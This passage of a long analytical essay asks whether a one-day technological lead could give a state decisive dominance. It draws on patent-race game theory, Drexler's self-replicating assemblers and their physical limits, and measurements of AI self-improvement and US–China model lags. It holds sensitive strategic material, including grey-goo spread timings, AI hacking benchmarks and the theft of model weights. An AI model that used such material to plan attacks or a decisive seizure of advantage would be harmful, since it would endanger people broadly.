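Suppose capability doubles with every 100 new ideas, and the leader has 50 that nobody else has. If the rest of the world finds 100 ideas a year, it needs six months to catch up. If it finds 1,000 a year, it needs only about 18 days. The leader's advantage in ideas is the same in both cases, but its lead in time is shorter when everyone else is moving faster. To remain six months ahead at the faster rate, it would need 500 secret ideas.

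The capability gap is about 1.4 to one in both cases, because the lag and the doubling time are both ten times shorter. The conjecture was that a tenfold speed-up makes the lead needed for dominance ten times shorter. When progress is mostly shared, the actual lead shrinks by the same factor, so the speed-up brings the leader no closer to dominance. One reader asked Kokotajlo whether dominance should depend on the lead in ideas in the first place. He answered that it might, and called his model "a bit janky".

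Whether a lead in time survives the speed-up depends on how much research is secret. Kokotajlo compares projects that keep all their discoveries secret to identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but the second stays three seconds behind. The leading project likewise keeps its lead in time, so a shorter doubling time produces a larger gap. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas instead come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the lead in time shrinks dramatically.

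Drexler was worried about secret military programmes, which are closer to the first case. His claim also starts from an existing lag, so Kokotajlo's mistake does not affect its arithmetic, but it does affect how likely such a lag is to last. When most research is public, the lag between rivals should shrink as progress accelerates, and a one-day lag in a slow period could become minutes in a fast one.

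Kokotajlo still held the conjecture and the view that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are fairly common. He also still thought that if one company did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, it would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. His review quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerates. Christiano's doubts were about companies and other small groups, but the two largely agreed that shorter leads could become enough for states, which are Drexler's subject.

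### Patent races

A small lead can sometimes settle a race without producing a large gap. This can happen in patent races, where several firms pursue an invention and only the first to succeed gets the patent. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) show in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that under some conditions a firm with an arbitrarily small head start makes its rival give up at once. They call this ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity.

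In their simplest model, a firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment rises with the time it has already spent on research, and neither firm can speed up its research. A firm on its own could expect a profit, but if two firms both continued to the end, each would expect a loss. One firm starts slightly early. If neither gave up, the early firm would be the first to reach the point where it could expect a profit from continuing even against a competitor. After that it would never quit, so the late firm would do better to stop. The late firm can foresee this, so it never starts. If it had, its chance of making the discovery first might have been almost as high as the early firm's, because luck still decides who succeeds first, but it could never have been higher.

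The result no longer holds if the follower can overtake the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues show this with a two-stage race, such as a preliminary invention followed by a finished design. A firm that is behind in the first stage may get lucky, complete it first, and even cause the former leader to drop out. A follower that is not too far behind may therefore stay in the race for a while.

Overtaking is also possible when firms learn about each other's work only after a delay. In this version, a firm can take one step per period, or two at more than twice the cost, and must choose before seeing its rival's choice. If both finish in the same period, the patent goes to the firm that has done more work, with a coin toss if they are equal. Suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 4, two steps cost 10, and the leader has one step left while the follower has two. In equilibrium, the follower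 gives up 88 percent of the time and otherwise takes two steps, hoping for a tie. To prevent a tie, the leader takes two steps 80 percent of the time. A follower two or more steps behind always gives up.

Halving the information delay halves the longest lag at which a follower will still compete. As the delay approaches zero, the model returns to ε-preemption. Better monitoring therefore makes small leads more decisive in this model, because the leader can respond before its rival catches up. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) later studied games in which each competitor has private information that changes over time, which is closer to the position of governments with secret programmes.

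An arms race between states differs from a patent race in two ways. Patent law guarantees a single winner, whereas the leader in an arms race wins everything only if its technology lets it dominate the others, which is the third premise of Drexler's argument. A firm can also quit and lose only what it has already spent. A government that quits may end up at the mercy of its rival, so it might keep going at odds that no firm would accept. Fudenberg and colleagues exclude the case in which staying in the race is always worthwhile, because preemption is then impossible. If governments see their race this way, a small lead would not end it, and the follower would go on spending as long as it had any chance of surviving.

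## Whether self-replicating machines could be fast enough

A one-day lag leaves a tenfold gap only if the leader's capability doubles at least every 7.2 hours. Drexler's replicator would double about 26 times in 7.2 hours, so on paper it is easily fast enough. Whether the second premise holds for replicators therefore depends on whether anyone could build such a machine and how long it could keep doubling that fast.

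### One copy in a thousand seconds

Drexler based the copying time on two estimates, which Freitas and Merkle quote. He estimated that the arms, tape reader, chemical processors and a simple computer would need fewer than 150 million atoms, and assumed a billion to leave a margin. A fast enzyme handles almost a million molecules a second, so he assumed that his machine would place a million atoms a second. At that rate, it would place a billion atoms in 1,000 seconds.

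He imagined one such replicator in a bottle of chemicals. If only the original made copies, there would be 36 copies after ten hours. Because every copy also makes copies, the population doubles 36 times in those ten hours and passes 68 billion. Together those machines would weigh between one and two milligrams, but after about 18 hours the population would weigh a tonne.

The 86 doublings in a full day would turn one replicator into about 1.5 million tonnes of replicators. The Earth has enough atoms, but no chemical industry could supply them in time. The last doubling alone would consume about 770,000 tonnes of feedstock in under 17 minutes. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, an estimate discussed below, it would also take about 77 terawatts of power. All humanity used about 12 terawatts in 1998, according to *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999). A leader that started the day with a gram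 of replicators would end it with more than the mass of the Moon.

A shortage of supplies would therefore stop the doubling well within the first day, as Drexler knew, and a shorter copying time would make almost no difference. A rival one day behind would not yet have its first machine when the leader's supplies ran short.

### Why Drexler expected a sudden military effect

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler expected replicating assemblers to make military hardware abundant within days. A state could build better aircraft and missiles without first inventing new weapons, by copying existing ones in stronger, lighter materials.

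New weapons might not take long either, because engineers can design products before the tools to build them exist, which he called *design-ahead*. They can calculate how a molecular gear should behave without being able to make one. They have already designed a few such parts, including a differential gear and a pump for neon gas, in enough detail for Freitas to list their chemical composition. A state that had spent ten years on such designs could start production as soon as it had an assembler.

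Designing ahead would remove a delay that protected states in the past. The first intercontinental missiles took years to get from drawings to launch sites, which gave rivals time to respond. But both sides can design ahead. If the follower also has a library of finished designs, it can begin production on the day its own assembler works, so it trails the leader by no more than its delay in getting the assembler. Untested designs also tend to contain mistakes. An engineer with an assembler can easily fix a gear that fails after an hour, but a new type of aircraft still needs test flights and pilot training.

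Drexler was also worried about replicators as weapons in themselves, spreading like germs. He thought that a dangerous replicator would be much simpler to design than a system able to stop all dangerous replicators, just as a bacterium is much simpler than an immune system. The attacker needs one design that works, while the defender has to prepare for designs it has never seen. (His proposed defences, active shields, were meant to be in place beforehand.)

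### Feedstock, power and error

A replicator that has to find its own materials may be much slower than one supplied with them in a bottle. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, compared the elements in published designs with those available in living matter and rock. Sulphur was the scarcest relative to what the designs needed, and collecting it could make copying up to 41 times slower. At that limit, Drexler's copying time of 1,000 seconds would become 11.4 hours, and a one-day lead would give the leader only about four times as many replicators.

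Bacteria copy themselves quickly partly because other organisms have already made their food. Szabo, in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, suggests that the simplest truly self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, which grows slowly, and that speed and generality probably trade off. A government would avoid this slowdown by giving its machines prepared chemicals, and could choose designs that use little sulphur. The machines would then depend on ordinary chemical plants, which expand more slowly than one doubling every 17 minutes.

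The energy requirement is harder to avoid. Freitas cites an estimate from Drexler's technical work of about 100 megajoules per kilogram of product for methods that make no special effort to save energy. Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015*, Drexler suggests that nanofactories, the desktop machines he later proposed, might need five or ten times the thermodynamic minimum. He compares this with the energy needed to make metals from ore.

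A country that devoted ten gigawatts, the output of about ten large nuclear reactors, to molecular manufacturing could make about 8,600 tonnes a day at 100 megajoules per kilogram. That is roughly the empty weight of 650 F-35 fighters. Once the power was fully used, faster assemblers would not increase this output, and the leader's stock would grow by the same amount each day instead of doubling. A rival with the same power supply but a one-day lag would be 8,600 tonnes behind. After two days of production the leader would have twice as much as the rival, but after ten days the ratio would be only ten to nine. The first day or two could still be very dangerous, but the enormous ratios in Drexler's arithmetic would never appear.

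The leader could escape this limit by having its machines build power plants too. Suppose they make solar panels weighing one kilogram per square metre, about a tenth as much as ordinary glass panels. With 20 percent efficiency and average sunlight of 200 watts per square metre, each square metre of panel produces 40 watts and takes about 29 days to collect the energy needed to make another. The doubling time is then about a month, however quickly the assemblers work, and a day's lag could be trivial. Panels a hundred times thinner could cut the doubling time to about seven hours, in which case a day's lag could be decisive.

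Errors also limit the speed. Freitas considers arms moving a hundred times faster than in Drexler's design, which might allow a copy every second, but they would give off much more heat, which makes molecular machines unreliable. For one type of force sensor, the chance of a wrong reading rises from 0.2 percent at room temperature to 16 percent at about 700°C. Freitas therefore thinks a one-second copying time is probably unachievable, and prefers about 100 seconds.

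Replication requires high accuracy even at moderate speeds. Drexler expected error rates as low as one in a trillion, according to Freitas and Merkle. At that rate, only about one in a thousand copies of a billion-atom machine would contain an error, compared with almost two-thirds of copies at a rate of one in a billion. Many errors might be harmless, and a factory could discard bad copies, but a replicator that makes too many bad copies stops multiplying.

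### How quickly replicators could spread

Freitas's main subject was *global ecophagy*, his name for runaway replicators eating the living world, better known as "grey goo". His best-known limit on their speed is waste heat. If the machines convert the biosphere too quickly, they heat the Earth's surface, and beyond a certain point they boil or burn their own food. With his usual estimate of 100 megajoules per kilogram, converting the biosphere slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would take about 20 months. A faster conversion would be hotter and so easier to detect from orbit.

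McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, questioned how strict this limit was, doubting Freitas's assumption that all the heat would constrain the replicators by forcing them to work at higher temperatures.

The heat limit matters less for an arms race, because a state does not need to convert the biosphere to win a war. In one of Freitas's examples, with a copying time of 100 seconds, heat begins to slow growth when the replicators weigh about 50 million tonnes, roughly ten times the displacement of the United States Navy. The 17 more doublings needed to convert the biosphere take about seven months, but an attacker could stop well before then. A concentrated arsenal would reach local limits on power and cooling much earlier, and satellites might detect it by the heat from its factories.

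Transport would also do little to slow a government. Replicators drifting on the wind from one place would need about a month to cover the globe. If a government used aircraft to release them at 100 evenly spaced sites, they would need three days, and with 10,000 sites they would need six hours.

Freitas concluded that watchful authorities could detect every scenario he examined early enough to respond. They would have little time in his "grey dust" scenario, in which airborne replicators live on sunlight and air. The replicators would block one percent of sunlight after 1.85 days, and all of it about three and a half hours later. His proposed countermeasure, a fleet of tiny robots carrying a fine net down through the atmosphere, would take about 24 hours per sweep. Sensitive dust monitors might give much earlier warning, and a net with 10,000 times as much mesh could finish a sweep in about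 15 minutes, but both would have to exist before the attack.

He identifies three advantages for defenders. They can prepare large numbers of machines beforehand, they can concentrate on attacking while the replicators must also copy themselves, and destroying a complex machine usually takes less effort than building one. For example, if a defending robot destroys a replicator in 100 seconds and the replicator needs 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one kilogram of defenders can hold ten kilograms of replicators in check.

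This is consistent with Drexler, who compared the difficulty of design. Freitas compared the effort of fighting once both designs exist, and he explicitly assumed the two sides had equal technology. A country that lags in replicators is likely to lag in the robots that destroy them, unless an ally provides those robots. Such a country loses the first advantage Freitas described, and the other two don't help it until it has machines of its own.

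### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University, thought assemblers were impossible. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he argued that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control the atoms in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms they carried. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters between Smalley and Drexler.

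Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would position reactive molecules, whose atoms are already bonded together. Enzymes and ribosomes guide reactions this way, without gripping each atom separately.

Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said it would need water. He argued that a machine limited to water-based chemistry could not make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon, so it could not build a radio or a laser. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and mechanical arms would bring molecules together in a dry environment, and precise positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. He expected each device to perform about a million steps a second as reliably as a computer's switches.

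Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will usually cause some reaction, but most of the time it will be the wrong one. Drexler had said that engineers could then change the conditions or choose a different product. Smalley thought the options that would work reliably would probably make up "a very, very short list".

The objection about fingers does not apply to what Drexler proposed. The claim about water is also too strong, since chemists carry out many reactions without it, and some enzymes work in other liquids. The short list is a more serious problem, especially for replication. A machine that can make 95 percent of its own parts is useful, but it cannot copy itself without a supply of the rest. Szabo raises the related possibility that no arrangement of, say, ten million carbon atoms can copy itself in practice. Only experiments can show whether enough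 of the reactions that should work in theory actually do.

*Chemical & Engineering News*, which ran the exchange between Drexler and Smalley, later published eight letters with mixed views on it. In the Foresight Institute's *Letters about Drexler/Smalley debate*, Ralph Merkle counts five in support of molecular manufacturing, one clearly opposed and two sceptical. Merkle was an ally of Drexler, and eight letters are a poor measure of opinion among chemists.

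### Factories that do not roam

In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing could be highly productive without any free-living replicators. Freitas and Merkle quote the paper's central point, that molecular manufacturing systems need not move about, live off natural resources or mutate. The smallest devices in these systems would be fixed parts of a factory and useless outside it.

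A free-living replicator would need much more. Freitas and Merkle reprint a list of requirements from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which studied the technology's risks. One tiny machine would have to travel, protect itself with a shell, carry complete instructions, break down whatever chemicals it found and build copies from the results. The Center judged that grey goo would have "essentially no military" value, though it could be used for blackmail. The same effort would produce better weapons of other kinds.

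Fixed factories make an accident much less likely, but they could still multiply quickly. The desktop factory Drexler designed in 1992 would weigh about a kilogram and make a kilogram of products in about an hour. If it could make all its own parts, it could also make another factory in about an hour. At that rate, one kilogram of factories would become nearly 17,000 tonnes in a day, if the owner could supply 230 gigawatts for the final hour. Setting up each copy could slow this considerably. If technicians needed a day to connect each new factory to its feedstock, power and cooling, the doubling time would be about a day, and a side that started a day late would still have about half as many factories as its rival.

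Phoenix and Drexler did not think the safer design solved the military problem. They thought weapons would be easier to build than free-living replicators and more likely to attract funding, so they considered the dangers a matter of military competition and arms control.

### Molecular machines and robots today

As of 2026, no laboratory has publicly demonstrated a general-purpose assembler or a nanofactory, let alone one that copies itself. In a January 2015 conversation with Open Philanthropy, Drexler did not expect nanofactories within ten years, although he thought a well-organised project might build one in that time. He expected the first devices to work in liquid and to help build harder, more precise machines until the liquid was no longer necessary. On that route, the leader would build several generations of slow, limited machines before a fast one.

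The best-known artificial machine that joins molecules in a set order is still very slow. David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester made it in 2013. It joined amino acids, as a ribosome does, but took about 12 hours to form each link. Running many such machines at once increases total output but does not shorten the time each one takes.

Robots have come closer to growing than to copying themselves. In *Robot Metabolism* (2025), Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University described bar-shaped robots that crawl, join with magnets and add more bars to the structures they form. One pyramid-shaped robot added a bar as a walking stick and moved downhill about two-thirds faster. People had made all the bars, including their motors and batteries, so the experiment showed only the easier half of replication, assembling finished parts.

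Larger self-copying systems could work with ordinary chemistry, but they would grow more slowly. Freitas and Merkle discuss projects in which a factory would need to grow for 2 to 20 years before it produced anything useful, and by then it might be nearly obsolete. They say that replicators that copy themselves in 1,000 seconds could increase capacity a millionfold in 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days. But a millionfold increase takes only twenty doublings, which at 1,000 seconds each would take 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours.

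In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate how quickly robot factories could build more robot factories if AI did all the thinking. They expect the whole system to double about once a year with existing physical technology. Robots, mines, smelters and chip plants would all have to grow together, so the slowest of them could hold back the rest. They think molecular machines might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks, but this estimate rests on comparisons with living things and past improvements in manufacturing, not on a design that anyone has tested.

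The formula for steady doubling gives the following gaps, assuming that both sides start with equal resources and neither runs out of supplies.

| Machinery | Doubling time | Gap from a one-day lag | Lag for a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's 1986 replicator | 1,000 seconds | About 10^26 | 55 minutes |
| Drexler's 1992 desktop factory | 1 hour | About 17 million | 3.3 hours |
| The 1986 replicator, collecting scarce sulphur | 11.4 hours | 4.3 | 38 hours |
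| Assemblers building their own solar panels (1 kg per square metre) | 29 days | 1.02 | 3 months |
| A hypothetical fast robot factory | 5 weeks | 1.02 | 4 months |
| Robot factories as Davidson and Hadshar expect them | 1 year | 1.002 | 3.3 years |

Among these, only Drexler's two designs make a one-day lead decisive, and only while the feedstock and power prepared for them last. A leader could build up both in advance, as it could prepare designs, but tanks and power stations on that scale would be hard to hide. The engineering behind robot factories is much less speculative. But at one doubling a year, a country would need a lead of more than three years to get ten times ahead, which is not much shorter than the American atomic monopoly.

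## Whether advanced AI could make a day matter

A program can be copied in minutes or hours and needs only a computer to run on, whereas a factory needs ore, power and technicians before it can build another factory. If AI systems did the research that leads to better AI systems, their designs could improve without waiting for mines or smelters. Drexler's second premise is therefore more likely to hold for AI than for replicators. There is also far more evidence to test it on, because AI companies now use their own models for part of this research.

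### What a day is worth now

A common measure of AI progress is the *task horizon*. METR, an American research organisation, estimates how long various tasks take skilled people and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model that completes half of the tasks that take a person two hours has a two-hour horizon. In early 2025, METR estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put the recent doubling time at roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

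With a doubling time of four months, a country one day behind trails by about 0.6 percent. Progress would have to be about 120 times faster than today for a one-day lag to leave a twofold gap, as a four-month lag does now. At that speed, a year of progress at today's pace would take three days. For a one-day lag to leave a tenfold gap, progress would have to be about 400 times faster than today.

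These figures depend heavily on the unit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and its GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 in April 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats each extra point as multiplying capability by about 2.7. On that scale, capability grew about 3 percent a day between the two models, doubling about every three weeks. The paper's main result does not depend on this choice of scale, but a "doubling" of capability means little unless the scale is specified.

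In May 2026 METR said task-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks, and the strongest models had already reached that length.

Neither measure tracks military capability. Doubling the length of the programming tasks a model can finish does not double the number of submarines it can find, and somebody still has to build and test any weapon it designs. Cunningham and colleagues make a related distinction between narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, and broad ones, which affect the wider economy. They think narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate soon, especially in software and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

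Hacking is probably the military activity most closely linked to such abilities. An attack program either works or fails, and it needs no factory. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The model turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A day can already matter in this kind of contest, although it is between an attacker and the people updating a browser.

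### AI that does AI research

A 120-fold increase in speed would have to come from progress feeding on itself. The mathematician I. J. Good described how this might happen in 1965, two decades before Drexler's book. He argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The term now usually means a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the making of better AI systems:

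1. Researchers and AI systems find a better algorithm, so that training a model of a given ability takes less computing power.
2. With the same chips as before, the company trains a more capable model.
3. The company puts the new model to work on research, where it achieves more than the last one did.
4. The next better algorithm arrives sooner.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years.

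Improvements become harder to find as the easy ones run out, so the explosion is less certain than Good believed. Suppose a company with a fixed number of people and chips raises the efficiency of its algorithms from 100 to 110 in a month. To grow by another 10 percent the next month, it must add 11 instead of 10. If its better model makes research 15 percent more productive, after allowing for the harder problems, it adds 11.5 and growth speeds up. If the gain is only 5 percent, it adds 10.5 and growth slows down. Cunningham and colleagues call the first outcome *self-sustaining acceleration*.

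*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number, like the one in epidemiology, to express a similar threshold. When the number is above one, the effects of small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. In the paper's simplest model, higher baseline productivity can speed up progress without changing whether improvements compound. A company that hires better researchers may therefore advance faster without crossing the threshold.

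Crossing the threshold would not by itself make a one-day lag matter. If the loop sped up until capability doubled every month, then slowed as easy ideas ran out, a country one day behind would trail by only about 2 percent.

### What could slow the loop

Each trip round the loop takes time. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this the generation time and argues that earlier work neglected it. Growth can approach infinity at a fixed date, as on the accelerating curve described earlier, only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

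Training a large model usually takes weeks or months. If it took 30 days, each new model would have to be about a billion times as capable as the last for capability to double once a day on average. Companies can make some improvements without retraining, such as giving a model better tools or rewriting the code that runs on its chips, and could use them the same day. But some of these improvements can add only a limited amount. If the code already gets half of the possible performance out of the chips, perfect code can only double performance.

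A short lag can matter even when generations are long, because new models arrive in steps. Suppose two countries each produce a model ten times better every 30 days, and one of them is always a day late. They are level for 29 days out of 30, and on the remaining day the leader's model is ten times better. If the same growth were smooth, it would double about every nine days, and a one-day lag would leave a gap of only 8 percent. To benefit from the steps, the leader would have to be ready to use each new model at once, because its advantage would last only a day.

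Computing power is another constraint, because researchers need it to test their ideas. In 2024, only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing went to final training runs and the rest went to experiments, according to an Epoch estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might have far more ideas than they could test. Nobody knows to what extent better thinking can replace experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025, but their results were inconclusive.

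Some algorithms also work well only at a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic progress yields a 2.5-fold gain a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If AI researchers mostly found methods of this kind, the benefits would come only with more chips. The world's AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, so it doubles roughly every seven months. At that rate, a country one day behind has 99.7 percent of the leader's computing power.

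More capable AI also earns more money, which buys more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), finds that automating research can offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, partly through this economic loop and partly through feedback between research fields. The economic loop could matter a great deal in a race lasting years, but it depends on ordering chips and building power stations, which takes more than a few days.

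The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall caused by energy or chip shortages unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. But Claude produces so much code that human review has already become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, under which the slower parts of a process set the pace when one part speeds up.

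A 120-fold speed-up would mean fitting a research cycle that now takes four months into a single day, including all the experiments, training and human decisions. By Amdahl's law, the work AI could not speed up would have to take no more than 20 minutes of what is now a 40-hour week.

### How strong the loop is in 2026

Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Leading means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude collaborated with people or led in more than 90 percent of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that companies have no standard way to measure this, and that using AI to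 evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

The 26 percent is Claude's share of the work, not a gain in speed. If Claude did that share instantly and nothing else changed, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with the remaining work may add much more. Anthropic's staff estimated in the spring of 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, though Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey put their own gains from AI at 1.4 to 2 times.

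Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold figure for a rough test of whether the loop can sustain itself. They calculated that, for this to happen, each additional ECI point would have to make research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain over those 16 points is about 9 percent a point, which is too little to sustain the loop.

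The inputs are too uncertain for this to be reassuring. The 15 percent threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The paper also lists Anson Ho's estimate of ten times a year. With that figure alone changed, the threshold would drop to about 7 percent and the loop would pass the test. But if the true productivity gain were 1.4 times, the bottom of the range in METR's survey, each point would add only about 2 percent and the loop would clearly fail. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point is probably rising.

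In a METR (2026) note about the paper, two of its authors listed several reasons why an acceleration might not last. They did not find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

Forecasters have considered more modest changes. In a METR study of August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 percent that the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave 8 percent. Effective computing power combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of algorithms. If tripling its growth rate also made capability grow three times as fast, the doubling time of capability would fall from four months to 40 days, and capability would grow by 1.7 percent a day.

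Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects more. In May 2026 he gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. Such a system would largely remove the human bottleneck, but it would still need chips and time for training.

### How far apart the leading models are

The best public measurements of lag compare closed models with *open-weight* ones, whose developers publish the weights so anyone can download and run the models. Weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves. The leading American companies keep their best models closed, and most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the comparison is a rough guide to the lag between the two countries.

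In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, as measured by the ECI. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the hacking ability of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with that of closed models. AISI gave the two models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. It also had them attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break into completely. In both cases the lag is the time since the release of a closed model that did about as well.

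| Test | Date | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index of many benchmarks | May 2026 | Best since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated network | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI's simulated network | July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 months |
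| Epoch's index of hacking ability | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI summarises its results as a lag of four to seven months. That range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the network than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been the best model at hacking in its time. The network had no active defenders, so neither result shows how the models would do against a well-guarded target.

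It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's estimate has fallen from the 6 to 10 months it measured for most of 2025, but Epoch's average rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

None of these methods could detect a lag of one day. Epoch gave Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model released in April 2026, a score of 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of that range, the model was at least eight months behind the best closed models, and at the top it was level with them.

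Release dates add to the uncertainty because companies often use a model themselves before they sell it. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

Estimates of the overall American lead over China disagree even more. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief puts it at two or three months, down from more than a year, but gives no source. The research institute Stanford HAI (2026) reports model ratings based on which of two answers people prefer. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 and Alibaba's 1,449, which under the usual formula means people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58 percent of the time.

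Tests of hacking show a much clearer American lead. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the same of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, released in July. One test used 41 flaws from the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. According to The Decoder, the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, while Kimi K3 could not manage the hardest levels. It is apparently easier to match the American models at giving pleasing answers than at carrying out difficult attacks, which are more relevant to a war.

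The lag between two sides' models also doesn't measure how many copies each side can run. GPU clusters are the groups of chips that train and run AI. As of May 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of their total performance worldwide and China had 15 percent, according to Adam Segal in *The AI Balance of Power*. Even with identical models, the United States could have run about five times as many copies as China.

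### Months or a day

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". In those months, AI might go from being about as able as people to being far more able. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) places him in what it calls the dominance doctrine, the view that the first country with sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over all others.

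Aschenbrenner's claim requires much less speed than Drexler's. The table gives the speed-up needed for each lag, relative to a four-month doubling time.

| Lag | Speed-up for a twofold gap | Speed-up for a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | None | 1.9 times |
| 4 months | None | 3.3 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 4.4 times |
| 1 month | 4 times | 13 times |
| 1 week | 17 times | 57 times |
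| 1 day | 120 times | 400 times |

A four- or fivefold acceleration is only a little more than the tripling that the experts in METR's study considered possible, and lags of three or four months already exist. One can therefore take Aschenbrenner's warning seriously and still doubt that a single day could matter. A tenfold gap on a benchmark might also give a much smaller advantage on a battlefield.

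Anthropic predicted in a pitch to investors, which Amadori and colleagues also quote, that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. No company had pulled away by March 2026, when Stanford HAI found the top four within 25 points of one another in its ratings. The forecast concerns what happens after 2026, so it could still prove right.

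### Copying, theft and the missing threshold

Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect the gap to grow once AI does the research. That requires the leader to keep its advances to itself, which is hard because its most valuable product is a file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which an ordinary connection of one gigabit per second could transfer in a little over two hours. The Soviet Union needed four years to turn a stolen bomb design into a bomb, but a government with stolen weights would need only suitable chips and software to run them.

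Theft becomes less useful as progress speeds up. If a thief needed a week to steal a model and get it working, the leader's model would by then be about 4 percent more capable at today's speed, but 128 times as capable if capability doubled every day. A stolen model that could do AI research would help the thief keep pace afterwards, if the thief had enough chips.

Rivals can also imitate a model without stealing it, by training their own on its answers, a method called *distillation*. The Decoder suggests this may be why Kimi K3 trails so far on difficult attacks. If so, distillation passes on some abilities better than others. It also depends on the leader letting outsiders use its model, which a secret military project would not do.

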